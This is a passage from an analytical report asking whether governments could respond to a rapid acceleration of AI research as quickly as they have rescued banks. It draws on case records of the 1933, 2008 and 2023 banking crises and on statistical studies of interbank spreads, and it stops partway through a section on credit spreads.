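# Market Signals in Financial Crises and Their Absence in an AI Acceleration Emergency

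## The comparison between bank rescues and an AI emergency

Governments have repeatedly rescued failing banks within days. It is unclear whether they could act as fast to limit or supervise AI development if AI systems began to improve AI systems at a dangerous pace, and part of the uncertainty is about what information they would have. A bank that has lost deposits all day can know by evening that it cannot pay the next day's withdrawals. An AI company whose research has doubled in pace faces no similar payment deadline. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated a speedup of this size at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

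### Bank runs, interbank spreads and share prices

A bank run is an outflow of deposits that feeds on itself, because people who withdraw late may get nothing. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and holds 10 in cash and 95 in loans, so that it owns 5 more than it owes. The loans will be repaid in full if the bank waits, but a quick sale brings only 80% of their value. The bank pays the first 10 of withdrawals from cash and then has to sell loans at a loss. By the time depositors have withdrawn 30, it has sold 25 of loans to raise 20, and it has 70 in loans left against 70 in deposits. Any further withdrawal leaves it with less in loans than it owes the remaining depositors. If everyone withdraws, the bank can pay out only 86, and the last 14 of deposits go unpaid.

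A depositor who expects fewer than 30 in 100 depositors to withdraw can safely keep their money in the bank, but one who expects more has good reason to withdraw quickly. The loans are equally sound in both cases, so a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. A guarantee removes the reason to rush. *No more bailouts*, from the University of Massachusetts research institute PERI, describes how regulators gave uninsured depositors a guarantee after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

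Banks also lend to one another, and they can lose confidence in one another much as depositors do. An interbank spread is the extra interest they charge each other over a nearly riskless rate. In 2007 and 2008 the usual measure was Libor minus the overnight index swap rate. Libor was the rate at which large banks reported that they could borrow from each other without collateral for a fixed period, such as three months. The swap rate reflects the average overnight rate that traders expect over the same period, and it includes little default risk because the two parties to a swap exchange only a difference in interest. Subtracting the swap rate from Libor removes most of the effect of expected central bank policy. The remaining spread mainly reflects lenders' fears that the borrower will not repay or that they will need the cash themselves. A spread of a tenth of a percentage point suggests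 that banks are lending freely, while one of three points suggests that they would rather not lend at all. World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* describes the change of mood behind such a jump, in which banks stop maximising profit and try to survive, and the first to act decisively is the most likely to succeed.

A share price is a summary of expectations. In the textbook version,

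$$P = \sum_{t} \frac{E[D_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $E[D_t]$ is the payment that investors expect the share to bring in year $t$ and $r$ is the return they demand for waiting and for bearing risk. The price falls when they expect less or demand more. It compresses a great many opinions into one number, and for the same reason the number alone cannot show which opinion changed. It also covers only what shareholders stand to gain or lose. Harm to other people enters the price only so far as it is likely to cost the company money.

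### AI research automation and the intelligence explosion

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build and improve AI systems. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines it broadly in its report on a July 2025 expert workshop, counting any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. By that definition, a programmer at an AI company who has a model write test code is already automating AI research. Recursive self-improvement is a much stronger notion, which the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help.

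An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in AI capability, driven by AI systems improving AI systems in a loop. The abstract of METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. The loop matters more here than the speed at any one moment. Suppose that capability could be measured in doublings (it has no agreed unit) and that the first doubling takes 12 months and the second 6. If AI keeps halving the time, the next doublings take 3 months, then 1.5, and the whole infinite series fits into 24 months, though some limit would stop it sooner. If the speedup instead happens only once, each further doubling takes 6 months.

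At month 18 an observer has exactly the same data in both cases. The data first differ at month 21, when the third doubling arrives in the explosive case but not in the other, and the explosive series then has only three months left. Real data would be much noisier. The experts at CSET's workshop disagreed for a related reason. They held different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not settle whether progress would accelerate or level off. CSET concludes that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

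### Five properties of a useful crisis signal

An official who must act within days needs to know how soon a signal arrives, who can see it, how hard it is to dispute, whether it points to danger or good news, and whether it implies a remedy.

Economists classify indicators as leading, coincident or lagging, depending on whether they move before, during or after an event. Deposit outflows are a coincident indicator of a bank run, and a bank can total them the same day. Measures of AI research speed take longer, because a developer has to train a model before anyone can score it, and then someone has to analyse the scores. METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. Whether 11 weeks is a long time depends on how fast AI research is moving. In the illustration above, it would hardly matter during the first doubling but would take up nearly all of the third.

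Some financial signals are more widely visible than others. A bank sees its own deposit outflow first and the supervisor hears of it by telephone, while everyone with a screen sees spreads and share prices at about the same time. The evidence on AI research automation is held inside the companies, and CSET describes public disclosure of it as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. Even an outsider invited to review the evidence may be unable to share it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Disclosure can also do harm. News of an outflow can lead more depositors to withdraw their money. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions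 partly on the ground that details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

A bank's staff can quickly agree on how much cash has been withdrawn. A share price is also easy to establish, though the reason it moved is often unclear. Research speed is harder to agree on because the measurement depends on which tasks are scored and which earlier period is used for comparison. Even people who accept the same figure can disagree about what produced it and whether it will last.

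The direction of a market signal is the property that commentators most easily overlook. A bank run is bad news for the bank, its depositors, its shareholders and the government, whereas faster AI research may be dangerous even though it is good news for the company that achieves it, its investors and many of its customers. A regulator who watched only an AI developer's share price could therefore see it rise when there was cause for alarm.

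Finally, an outflow from a bank suggests how to respond. The bank lacks cash, so a central bank can lend it some against its loans, or the state can guarantee deposits. If the loans are bad, the bank needs new capital or closure instead, and the outflow does not show which case applies. If an AI company's research doubles in pace, that measurement alone does not show whether the right response is a pause in training, tighter security, resident inspectors, compulsory disclosure or nothing at all.

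### When the signal is also the harm

Even with better data, a measure of AI progress would also differ from a bank run because withdrawals are both a measure of the danger and the danger itself. Each one brings the bank nearer to the point where it cannot pay. The bank has promised to pay on demand, so officials face a deadline when it opens in the morning. Doing nothing is therefore a decision, and its result is visible to everyone by midday. The damage also spreads through other banks. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the financial system, considers a cyberattack that would be a costly nuisance on a calm day. On 1 October 2008, just after Lehman Brothers failed, the same attack would have amplified the crisis by causing doubt about payments and hoarding of cash.

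The acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in an earlier reference period, so a factor of two means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did before. It only describes the pace of progress and, unlike a bank deposit, gives nobody the right to demand money. Any harm would come later, from what people or AI systems do with the new capabilities, and until then a government can always wait for another month of data.

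Two imaginary cases separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the deadline. In the first, a run begins at a bank whose computers have failed, so no one can total the withdrawals, but the cash still runs out and officials have to act by morning. In the second, a public gauge shows the exact speed of AI research, hour by hour. Officials know far more than they do today but can still put off a decision. If both descriptions are right, some of the speed of bank rescues came from the deadline, and better measurement would not put officials in an AI emergency under the same pressure to act quickly.

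An agreed trigger, a measured value at which an authority has promised to act, could supply part of the missing market signal. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends that governments set up crisis powers for AI with trigger conditions defined in advance. It points to the scheme that scores the world's most important banks, where passing a threshold automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Such a trigger creates an obligation to act on a measurement, but a government can suspend the rule behind it, and people have to accept the score.

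### The argument and the replies to it

The argument that missing market signals would slow a government down has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments rescued banks quickly partly because market signals showed officials, early and clearly, that the banks were in danger.
2. A dangerous acceleration of AI research would give no signal as early or as clear.
3. An AI emergency response would therefore be slower.

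The first premise is causal, so supporting it requires some reason to think that officials would have acted later without the price signals, not just a record of them acting after prices fell. The word "partly" also leaves the size of the effect open, and if the signals shortened a week of negotiations by only a few hours, the comparison implies little about AI. The second premise is about the evidence available now, and better audits or compulsory reporting could make it false.

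The conclusion also assumes that nothing else in an AI emergency would make up for the missing signals. Its use of "slower" is ambiguous. It could mean slower than a bank rescue, which could easily be true for reasons unrelated to information, since a central bank can lend on the day it is asked and an authority responsible for AI may have no comparable power. It could also mean slower than the same AI response would have been with good signals. Only the second meaning addresses whether better measurement would help a government respond faster. That claim is harder to establish because nobody has yet observed an AI emergency response, with or without such signals.

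Critics have three main replies. First, legal powers and political will may matter more than information, because officials can act on poor evidence if they have both and will not act on good evidence if they have neither. Second, a serious cyberattack by AI agents, or some other event, could raise the alarm even while the speed of research stayed hidden. Third, market prices for AI now exist in the shares of chipmakers and cloud companies and, with the listing that Anthropic planned for November 2026, in those of a leading developer.

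### Comparisons already in print

A short search found no author who makes this argument. Chatham House comes closest. It studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic for lessons about AI. It argues that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held at once: the harm fell on all major economies alike, institutions already existed, authority was concentrated, and there was "epistemic clarity". Chatham House uses that term to mean that experts understood how financial trouble spreads and had a common language for it, not that markets provided clear signals. Its discussion leaves out deposit outflows, interbank spreads and share prices.

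Chatham House's other two cases somewhat weaken the argument from signals. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, about as clear a signal as there could be, yet it led to very little international governance because, Chatham House argues, no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. During the pandemic, governments had daily counts of cases and deaths, but cooperation still failed amid quarrels over the origin of the disease, distrust of experts and competition for vaccines. However, Chatham House chose its three cases for their differences, and all four conditions were present in the one success, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. It is also mostly about whether crises produce lasting institutions, rather than how quickly the first intervention comes. Chatham House observes that pre-drafted treaties and agreements sit in government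 offices until an emergency, a scandal or a change in political opinion builds support for action on their subject. Drafting early therefore saves time only once something else has made governments willing to act.

Related work addresses other parts of the problem. *After the AI Crash* (2026) urges the US Congress to prepare now for a collapse in AI investment, arguing that lawmakers in a rush shelve broader reforms that take time to write. Market signals would be plentiful in such a crisis. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) covers triggers and thresholds for AI incidents, and CSET covers indicators of research automation that governments might collect. The argument about market signals therefore has to draw on separate literatures on bank runs, crisis government and the measurement of AI research, where most of the evidence was gathered to answer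 other questions.

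## Case records: which numbers moved officials in 1933, 2008 and 2023

American officials closed every bank in the country in March 1933, rescued an insurer and guaranteed money market funds in September 2008, and protected all the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Each time, somebody had been watching a number worsen daily or hourly. The records show fairly clearly what the number was and who could see it, but less clearly whether officials acted because of it.

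### March 1933: gold in New York

In 1933 anyone could exchange dollars for gold, and the law required each regional bank of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to hold gold worth 40% of the paper currency it had issued. On Wednesday 1 March the gold at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fell below that limit. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* describes an urgent message to Washington in which the bank's head, George Harrison, refused to take further responsibility for running it with deficient reserves. The Federal Reserve Board considered suspending the requirement for thirty days. Harrison answered that this would not stop the outflow and asked for a national bank holiday, a temporary closure of every bank in the country.

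He could see the New York bank's daily gold reserves, which few other people could. Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, published daily figures from the bank's archives. The reserves stood at $965 million on 1 February, $711 million on 1 March and $381 million on 4 March, so the average loss rose from about $9 million a day in February to $110 million a day at the start of March. The weekly totals for the whole Federal Reserve System showed a loss of only 18% between 1 February and 8 March, while New York alone had lost 61% by 4 March. The weekly totals missed the low point because it fell between two reporting dates, and gold had begun to return by the second.

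Some signs were public too. People held $7.25 billion in cash by the week ending 8 March, according to Financial History (2023), up from an average of about $5.36 billion over the six weeks to 8 February. The pound rose from $3.28 in December to $3.47 on 3 March, and the market for dollars in Paris collapsed the same day. Historians disagree about whether the domestic drain of cash or the loss of gold mattered more. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, among others, put domestic causes first. Wigmore argues, without claiming that gold was the only cause, that its loss explains why the bank holiday came when it did. He says people wanted gold largely because they expected Franklin Roosevelt, the president-elect, to devalue the dollar.

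Only the president could declare a national bank holiday, and Herbert Hoover, in his last days in office, refused to see the officials who wanted to ask him for one. He had insisted since losing the election that he would not act on the banks without Roosevelt's public endorsement, which Roosevelt would not give. By Saturday 4 March, all twelve Federal Reserve Banks were closed, and banks in 37 states had closed or restricted withdrawals. Roosevelt took the oath that day and issued the proclamation at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, using drafts that officials had prepared for Hoover.

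The proclamation came between four and five days after Harrison's warning and about 36 hours after the change of president. The delay could also be measured from much earlier, since *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed* (2009) counts a month-long run before the proclamation. Most of the delay after 1 March had little to do with poor information. The gold reserve had crossed a legal threshold, and the official closest to it had named a remedy, but there was not yet a president willing to use it.

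### 15 to 19 September 2008: one week, three firms

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September 2008. Its share price had been falling for months, and a weekend of talks with possible buyers had failed. The government did not rescue it, and officials later said they had no legal way to lend to a firm with so little good collateral, a claim critics still dispute.

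The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. Rating agencies downgraded it later that Monday, which obliged it to hand over billions of dollars in collateral to the firms that had bought the protection. Its shares fell about 60% that day. The more useful number was the gap between the cash AIG had and the cash it owed, which only the company and the New York Fed could estimate. On Tuesday evening, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

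The Reserve Primary Fund was a money market fund, a type of fund that makes short-term loans to companies and banks. At that time, such funds let investors withdraw any day at a fixed price of one dollar a share. This one held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1% of its assets. Investors asked for roughly $40 billion back within two days. On Tuesday afternoon the fund valued the Lehman debt at zero and announced a share price of 97 cents. It had promised the full dollar to everyone who asked before three o'clock, so a loss of about 1% became a loss of about 3% for the remaining investors.

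A price of 97 cents was public and almost impossible to misread, because the fund's whole appeal was a price that never moved. Investors withdrew around $300 billion from similar funds that week, and the interbank spread jumped. On Friday 19 September, less than three days after the fund's announcement, the Treasury said it would guarantee money market funds.

Officials did not consistently respond faster when the signal was more public. Lehman declined publicly for months and went bankrupt, while AIG, whose need for cash was mostly hidden, received a loan within about a day. Lehman's failure probably helps explain the AIG loan, because by Tuesday officials had seen what the collapse of a large firm could do to the rest of the market. The three cases are therefore not independent, and officials were already primed to act when they learned of AIG's need for cash.

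### 8 to 12 March 2023: Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology and life science companies and took their deposits, about 94% of which were above the insured limit. It had put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The Federal Reserve's inspector general partly blamed what followed on management's poor explanation of the plan (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). Several venture capital firms, including Founders Fund and Union Square Ventures, advised the start-ups they had invested in to withdraw their deposits (Weinstein, 2023, *$42 billion in one day*).

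On Thursday 9 March, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours. The bank's state regulator, California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI), put the requests at nearly 25% of total deposits of about $166 billion (DFPI, 2023). DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) records that the bank closed the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million. Regulators helped it try to move collateral from elsewhere so that it could borrow, but it still failed to cover the batch of payments that the Federal Reserve presented for settlement.

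Between Thursday evening and Friday morning, the bank warned supervisors that it expected depositors to withdraw more than $100 billion on Friday. California regulators closed the bank that morning and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits.

CNBC (2023) reported that actual and expected withdrawals in the run came to 81% of deposits, while the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review gives roughly 85%. The figures differ mostly because they use different deposit totals, $175 billion and $166 billion. The difference didn't affect the decision, because the bank couldn't have paid either share.

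Uninsured depositors could still have lost money after Silicon Valley Bank was closed. On Sunday 12 March (the date given in MUFG's *A closer look at Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023), the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced joint measures that protected every depositor at the bank. Because the bank was already closed, officials were probably responding to deposit losses at other banks that weekend. Signature Bank in New York had lost 20% of its deposits on Friday, and First Republic in San Francisco had lost 14%. The Federal Reserve's review cannot confirm this because it leaves out the wider panic. That panic was serious, with three of the four largest bank failures in US history occurring within two months, according to Metrick's *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the Panic of 2023*.

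### Private outflows and public share prices

Nobody outside the bank and its regulators knew the size of the outflow while it was happening. California disclosed the $42 billion in its closure order on Friday, and the press reported it by the next morning. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, disclosed the $100 billion in Senate testimony on 28 March.

The share price was public throughout but gave little warning. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, it fell from its peak in November 2021 through the end of 2022, held fairly steady until the announcement of 8 March, and then dropped sharply. A week before the announcement, 23 of the 24 analysts who covered the share rated it a "buy" or a "hold". The ratings agencies had kept their ratings stable since 2015. Among the public series, only the volume of bets against the share moved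 early, and it began rising in April 2022.

Other runs were just as hard to see from outside. A newspaper described the 2008 run on Wachovia as silent only after it was over, and the details of that year's run on Citibank have never come out. A private signal could still be useful in a bank rescue if it reached an official who could act. Silicon Valley Bank had a strong reason to report its outflow promptly because it needed regulators' help to raise cash that night, whereas an AI developer whose research has sped up has no such reason to report it.

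### How the run compares with earlier ones

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) compares the recent runs with the worst ones of 1984 and 2008. The last column of the table below shows each bank's average loss per business day of the run.

| Bank | Run began | Deposits insured | Outflow | Duration | Average loss per business day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
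| Continental Illinois | 7 May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual | 8 September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 16 days | 0.8% |
| Wachovia | 15 September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more expected | 1 day | 25% |
| Signature Bank | 10 March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more expected | 1 day | 20% |
| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 32% | 57% | about 7 to 14 days | 6% to 11% |

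Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits about thirty times as fast as Washington Mutual. The St. Louis Fed doubts that smartphones explain much of the difference. Large companies could already move money electronically in the late 1970s, and in 1984 depositors were withdrawing from Continental Illinois by wire while its lobby stayed calm. Newer technology might have let smaller depositors withdraw some hours sooner, or a day or two. The more unusual feature of 2023 was that the depositors resembled one another or had the same backers, so they left together. They were also few and large. Signature's run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each.

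The table is poor evidence that officials respond faster to faster runs, because the duration of a run depends partly on the response. Officials had more than two weeks with Washington Mutual and one night with Silicon Valley Bank, but a run stops when they close the bank, guarantee its debts or find a buyer. Continental's run lasted ten days in part because the authorities stepped in on the tenth. A regression of response time on run duration would therefore have response time partly on both sides of the equation.

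The exceptions are more informative. First Republic lost well over half its deposits by late March 2023, a far larger share than Silicon Valley Bank had lost when California closed it. Yet regulators did not close First Republic until 1 May. A group of large banks had placed $30 billion with it, withdrawals had stabilised, and it could still pay depositors. Silvergate, a California bank that served cryptocurrency firms, lost 52% of its deposits in late 2022, possibly within a week. It announced in March 2023 that it would wind itself down, and no rescue followed for a bank that had been only the 128th largest in the country.

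In 2008, supervisors feared that Citibank would lose 2% of its deposits a day and calculated that a loss of 7.2% would use up its available cash. At that rate, the bank had less than four business days. In most of these cases, when a bank would run out of cash seems to have mattered more to officials than the percentage of deposits it was losing. They could tolerate a large outflow if the bank could still pay the next morning.

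### Sixteen months of findings and one night of withdrawals

Silicon Valley Bank also allows a comparison within one bank, because its supervisors had a second kind of evidence. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices of problems that a bank has to fix), about three times the number at similar firms. Six of them, issued on 2 November 2021, concerned how the bank would find cash under stress, including weaknesses in its emergency funding plan and its assumptions about depositors.

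In the autumn of 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's review, the supervisory team considered rating the bank's governance deficient. The team and staff in Washington decided that they lacked the support for a downgrade, since a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. The downgrade came on 17 August 2022. A rating that low normally leads to an informal enforcement agreement, and staff spent more than seven months drafting one. The San Francisco Fed, supervisors and lawyers at the Board, and the California regulator all had to review the text, and they delayed it further while considering whether upcoming examinations might add to it. The draft cited in the review is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

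Supervisors had plenty of numbers during this period. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it had enough cash for a crisis. The Federal Reserve concluded that the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action, but supervisors and the bank both treated it as an operational matter. The bank had also breached its internal limit on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 management responded by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay, without reducing the actual risk. One standard ratio for smaller banks made the funding look stable because it counted large uninsured accounts as core deposits.

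Senior officials also received an outflow figure in a memo of 1 December 2022, which reported that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion so far that year, or 12.5% of their balances. This was more than they withdrew on 9 March, but it was spread over eleven months and had an innocent explanation, that start-ups were spending their cash, so it prompted only a memo. A briefing to the Board on 14 February 2023 named the bank as an example of a large firm with significant safety and soundness risks, and the run began 23 days later.

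The December figure was also a clear count of money, but it gave no date on which the bank would be unable to pay. The deadline therefore probably explains more of the difference in speed between the memo and the closure than the quality of the measurement does. This weakens the idea that officials respond to outflows because outflows are clear.

Clarity also mattered because people could dispute the slow evidence but not the cash balance. California's closure order said the bank was in "sound financial condition" before 9 March, though seven months earlier the same department had jointly signed the letter that rated its governance deficient. The Federal Reserve found that weaknesses had built up over a long period through 2022. On the evidence in the review, the Federal Reserve's account is much stronger. Regulators who had worked on the same bank still described its health in opposite terms,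 but none of them disputed the negative balance of $958 million.

The Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had been too deliberative and too intent on gathering more evidence. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof and to reduce the burden on firms. The supervisors' findings stayed confidential until the bank had failed (Saphir, 2023, *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors*), so depositors and investors could not use them to press for faster action.

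Evidence about the speed of AI research looks more like the 31 findings than the overnight outflow, because a reasonable official can always ask for one more examination. The comparison is limited, though, because the findings and the outflow differed in legal effect as well as clarity. California could seize the bank once it was unable to pay, whereas the findings mainly supported letters, ratings and negotiated agreements. The review was also written with hindsight. Other banks of similar size had about ten open findings each and most survived, so a supervisor who acted drastically on findings alone would sometimes have been wrong.

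### What the case records leave out

These episodes are famous because the government stepped in. One can nearly always find an alarming number that preceded a rescue, but similar numbers may have preceded many failures that drew no rescue. Thousands of US banks failed in the three years before the 1933 holiday, and about 4,000 never reopened after it. More than 300 failed between 2008 and 2010, and most of them left no record of emergency weekend meetings in Washington. A fair test would take every bank that suffered a heavy outflow and measure how often, and how soon, officials acted.

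Selection also biases case records in the other direction. If supervisors fix a weak bank early, on ambiguous evidence, there is no run or outflow to record. The records therefore miss cases where poor signals were good enough, which may make clear signals look more necessary than they are.

The effect of legal powers is even harder to separate from that of signals, because in every rescue officials had both an alarming number and an existing law they could interpret broadly enough to act. In 1933 Roosevelt closed the banks under a 1917 law on trade with wartime enemies, a legal basis so doubtful that Congress approved the closure retroactively on 9 March. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent to AIG under an emergency power Congress had given it in 1932, and the Treasury backed money market funds with a fund created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar. In 2023 the agencies relied on a 1991 exception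 that lets them protect uninsured depositors when a bank's failure threatens the wider system.

A case with an equally alarming number but no usable law would help show how much the number contributed. Lehman might be that case, if officials were right that they could not legally lend to it. If they were wrong, they had months of public warning and an available remedy that they chose not to use.

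## Statistical studies: how early and how clear market signals are

Statistical studies largely avoid the selection problem in the case records, because they also include years without crises and banks that survived. They suggest that market signals quickly show that distress has begun but are weaker as advance warnings, and that they often leave the cause and the remedy in dispute. If so, the premise that officials received early and clear signals of danger is only partly right.

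### The interbank spread, August 2007 to October 2008

Before August 2007 the interbank spread hardly moved. On Thursday 9 August, traders in New York, London and other centres saw interest rates on loans between banks jump within hours (Taylor and Williams, *A Black Swan in the Money Market*, 2009). The values below up to January 2008 come from the Federal Reserve Bulletin's annual review of bank profits, *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2007*, and later values come from the review's 2008 edition (2009).

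| Date | Three-month Libor minus swap rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2006 to mid-2007 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Start of August 2007 | 0.12 |
| After one overnight jump in early August | 0.25 |
| After a second overnight jump | 0.48 |
| 31 August 2007 | 0.78 |
| Early November 2007 | 0.41 |
| Early December 2007 | 1.06 |
| January 2008 | about 0.30 |
| Second quarter of 2008 | about 0.70 |
| Mid-October 2008 (peak) | about 3.60 |

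The two jumps in August are about as sudden as financial data get, but the months that followed were much harder to interpret. By early November the spread had almost halved, a month later it had more than doubled, and in January 2008 it was back to about 0.30. An official could reasonably have concluded from the January figure that the worst was over, yet the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March. If the Federal Reserve had set a trigger at half a percentage point, the spread would have risen past it at least three times before Lehman Brothers failed. A trigger of one point would have gone off in December 2007, nine months before Lehman failed, and the spread would then have dropped back below it.

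On Tuesday 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve left its policy rate at 2%. In its statement, it acknowledged that strains in financial markets had increased significantly, but it also named inflation as a significant concern. That evening it agreed to lend to AIG, which was about to run out of cash. It did not conclude that the wider economy needed lower interest rates until 8 October, when it cut the policy rate by half a point. Officials could not have settled that question by looking at the interbank spread, which measures trouble between banks but not how much that trouble will reduce spending elsewhere.

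### Fear of default or shortage of cash

Lenders charge the spread because they fear default or may need the cash themselves, and borrowers have their own reason to pay extra for a long loan. The St. Louis Fed (2008) explained that the alternative is to borrow afresh every day at whatever the overnight rate happens to be. The spread $s$ is therefore roughly a sum,

$$s = d + \ell$$

where $d$ is the premium for the risk of default and $\ell$ is the premium for tying up cash. Anyone can observe $s$, but a spread of 0.70 could be 0.60 of fear and 0.10 of cash shortage, or the reverse.

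In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began auctioning fixed-term loans to banks through its new Term Auction Facility. If the spread was mostly a cash premium, these loans should have lowered it. John Taylor of Stanford University and John Williams, then at the San Francisco Fed, tested this using several measures of default risk. They found robust evidence that fear of default had raised the spread, but no robust evidence that the auctions had lowered it. They repeated both findings in a follow-up, *Further Results on a Black Swan in the Money Market*.

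McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang, three economists linked to the New York Fed, reached a different conclusion from the same episode. In *The Effect of the Term Auction Facility*, a draft dated 1 May 2008, they found that Libor tended to fall when the Federal Reserve announced or held an auction. McAndrews and colleagues later reported more specifically, in *Did the Fed's Term Auction Facility Work?* (2011), that the auctions had reduced the cash premium, as the Federal Reserve intended.

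Part of the disagreement is about statistical method. In a later version of their paper, McAndrews and colleagues argued that a regression on the daily level of the spread will miss either a permanent or a temporary effect of the auctions. Suppose an auction permanently lowers the spread from 0.70 to 0.65. A regression that compares the level on the day of the auction with the level on later days shows no difference, because the spread is 0.65 on all of them. A regression on daily changes shows a fall of 0.05 on the day of the auction and no change afterwards.

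This is a good reason not to treat the lack of an effect in Taylor and Williams's results as proof that the auctions failed. The auctions also took place when banks were already under strain, which makes any benefit harder to detect. But the criticism doesn't undermine their other finding, that fear of default had pushed the spread up. Both groups could be right if fear caused most of the rise and the auctions relieved a smaller part of it.

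The two explanations called for different remedies, as they do when a single bank loses deposits. Central bank loans would help sound banks that were short of cash, but fears of insolvency would last until the government identified the banks with losses, added capital or guaranteed debts. Lending to an insolvent bank delays dealing with its losses and can add to them, while putting public capital into a sound bank exposes taxpayers to a risk that a loan would have avoided.

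By the end of 2008 governments and central banks had tried a wide range of measures. A study by Yacine Aït-Sahalia and colleagues, summarised in *The impact of policy initiatives on credit spreads*, found that central bank lending, guarantees of bank debt and public capital together lowered the risk premium on lending between banks. This is encouraging evidence for the measures, but it cannot settle the older dispute about what had raised the premium, because several measures were introduced close together.

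### Banks that reported their own borrowing costs

Another weakness of Libor was that it relied on what banks reported about themselves. A bank that reported an unusually high rate revealed that other banks distrusted it, so banks in worse positions had more reason to report a lower rate.

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to settle with American and British authorities. The authorities found that during the crisis its managers had told staff to submit rates below the bank's real borrowing cost so that it would not look weak. That December, American regulators found similar conduct at UBS. Some officials had heard about the problem much earlier, in April 2008, when a Barclays employee told a New York Fed analyst by telephone that the bank was not posting an honest rate.

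Outsiders could look for under-reporting by comparing Libor with prices that the banks did not set themselves, such as the cost of insuring a bank's debt against default. The International Monetary Fund's chart *Spread Between Highest and Lowest Three-Month U.S. Dollar LIBOR Contributions* (2008) plotted the range of the banks' submissions beside the range of these insurance costs. If two banks' insurance costs move far apart while their submissions stay close together, at least one submission is worth checking. The difference would not prove under-reporting, because insurance costs also change with conditions in the insurance market.

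Under-reporting made the spread too small, especially when banks were most frightened, so the true peak in October 2008 may have been above 3.60. It is hard to say how large the error was. The calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions, so one dishonest bank could shift the average only a little, and a large error would have required several.

Even so, Libor did not hide the crisis, because by then traders had an alternative, the New York Funding Rate, compiled by the broker ICAP. In a market commentary of 29 October 2008, *Interbank Lending Remains Under Pressure*, Twiggs (2008) called this rate "less open to manipulation" and put the one-month spread based on it at close to 2.5 points. That spread cannot be compared directly with the three-month figures, but it would still have led anyone who distrusted Libor to conclude that banks were afraid to lend.

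The best defence of the spread as a signal is that it made clear in August 2007 that something had gone wrong, even though economists argued about its cause for years and at least two banks falsified their contributions to it. The New York Fed put extra cash into the market on Friday 10 August, one day after the jump. The overnight rate dropped sharply, but the rates on longer loans did not come down. The Federal Reserve knew about the distress within a day but took until December to set up auctions aimed at those longer loans. Some of those four months presumably went on designing the auctions and waiting to see whether the trouble would pass.

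### Calm bond markets and falling bank shares

Whether markets give warning before a crisis is a separate question, and one episode cannot answer it. Krishnamurthy and Muir (2017), in *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis*, collected about 150 years of bond prices from 19 countries, with 39 crises among them. They studied credit spreads, the difference in yield between a country's riskier and safer bonds. Because bonds in one country may be much riskier than in another, they divided each spread by that country's own average,

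$$\hat{s}_{i,t} = \frac{s_{i,t}}{\bar{s}_i}$$

so that a value of 1 is normal for country $i$ and a value of 1.5 is 50% above normal.

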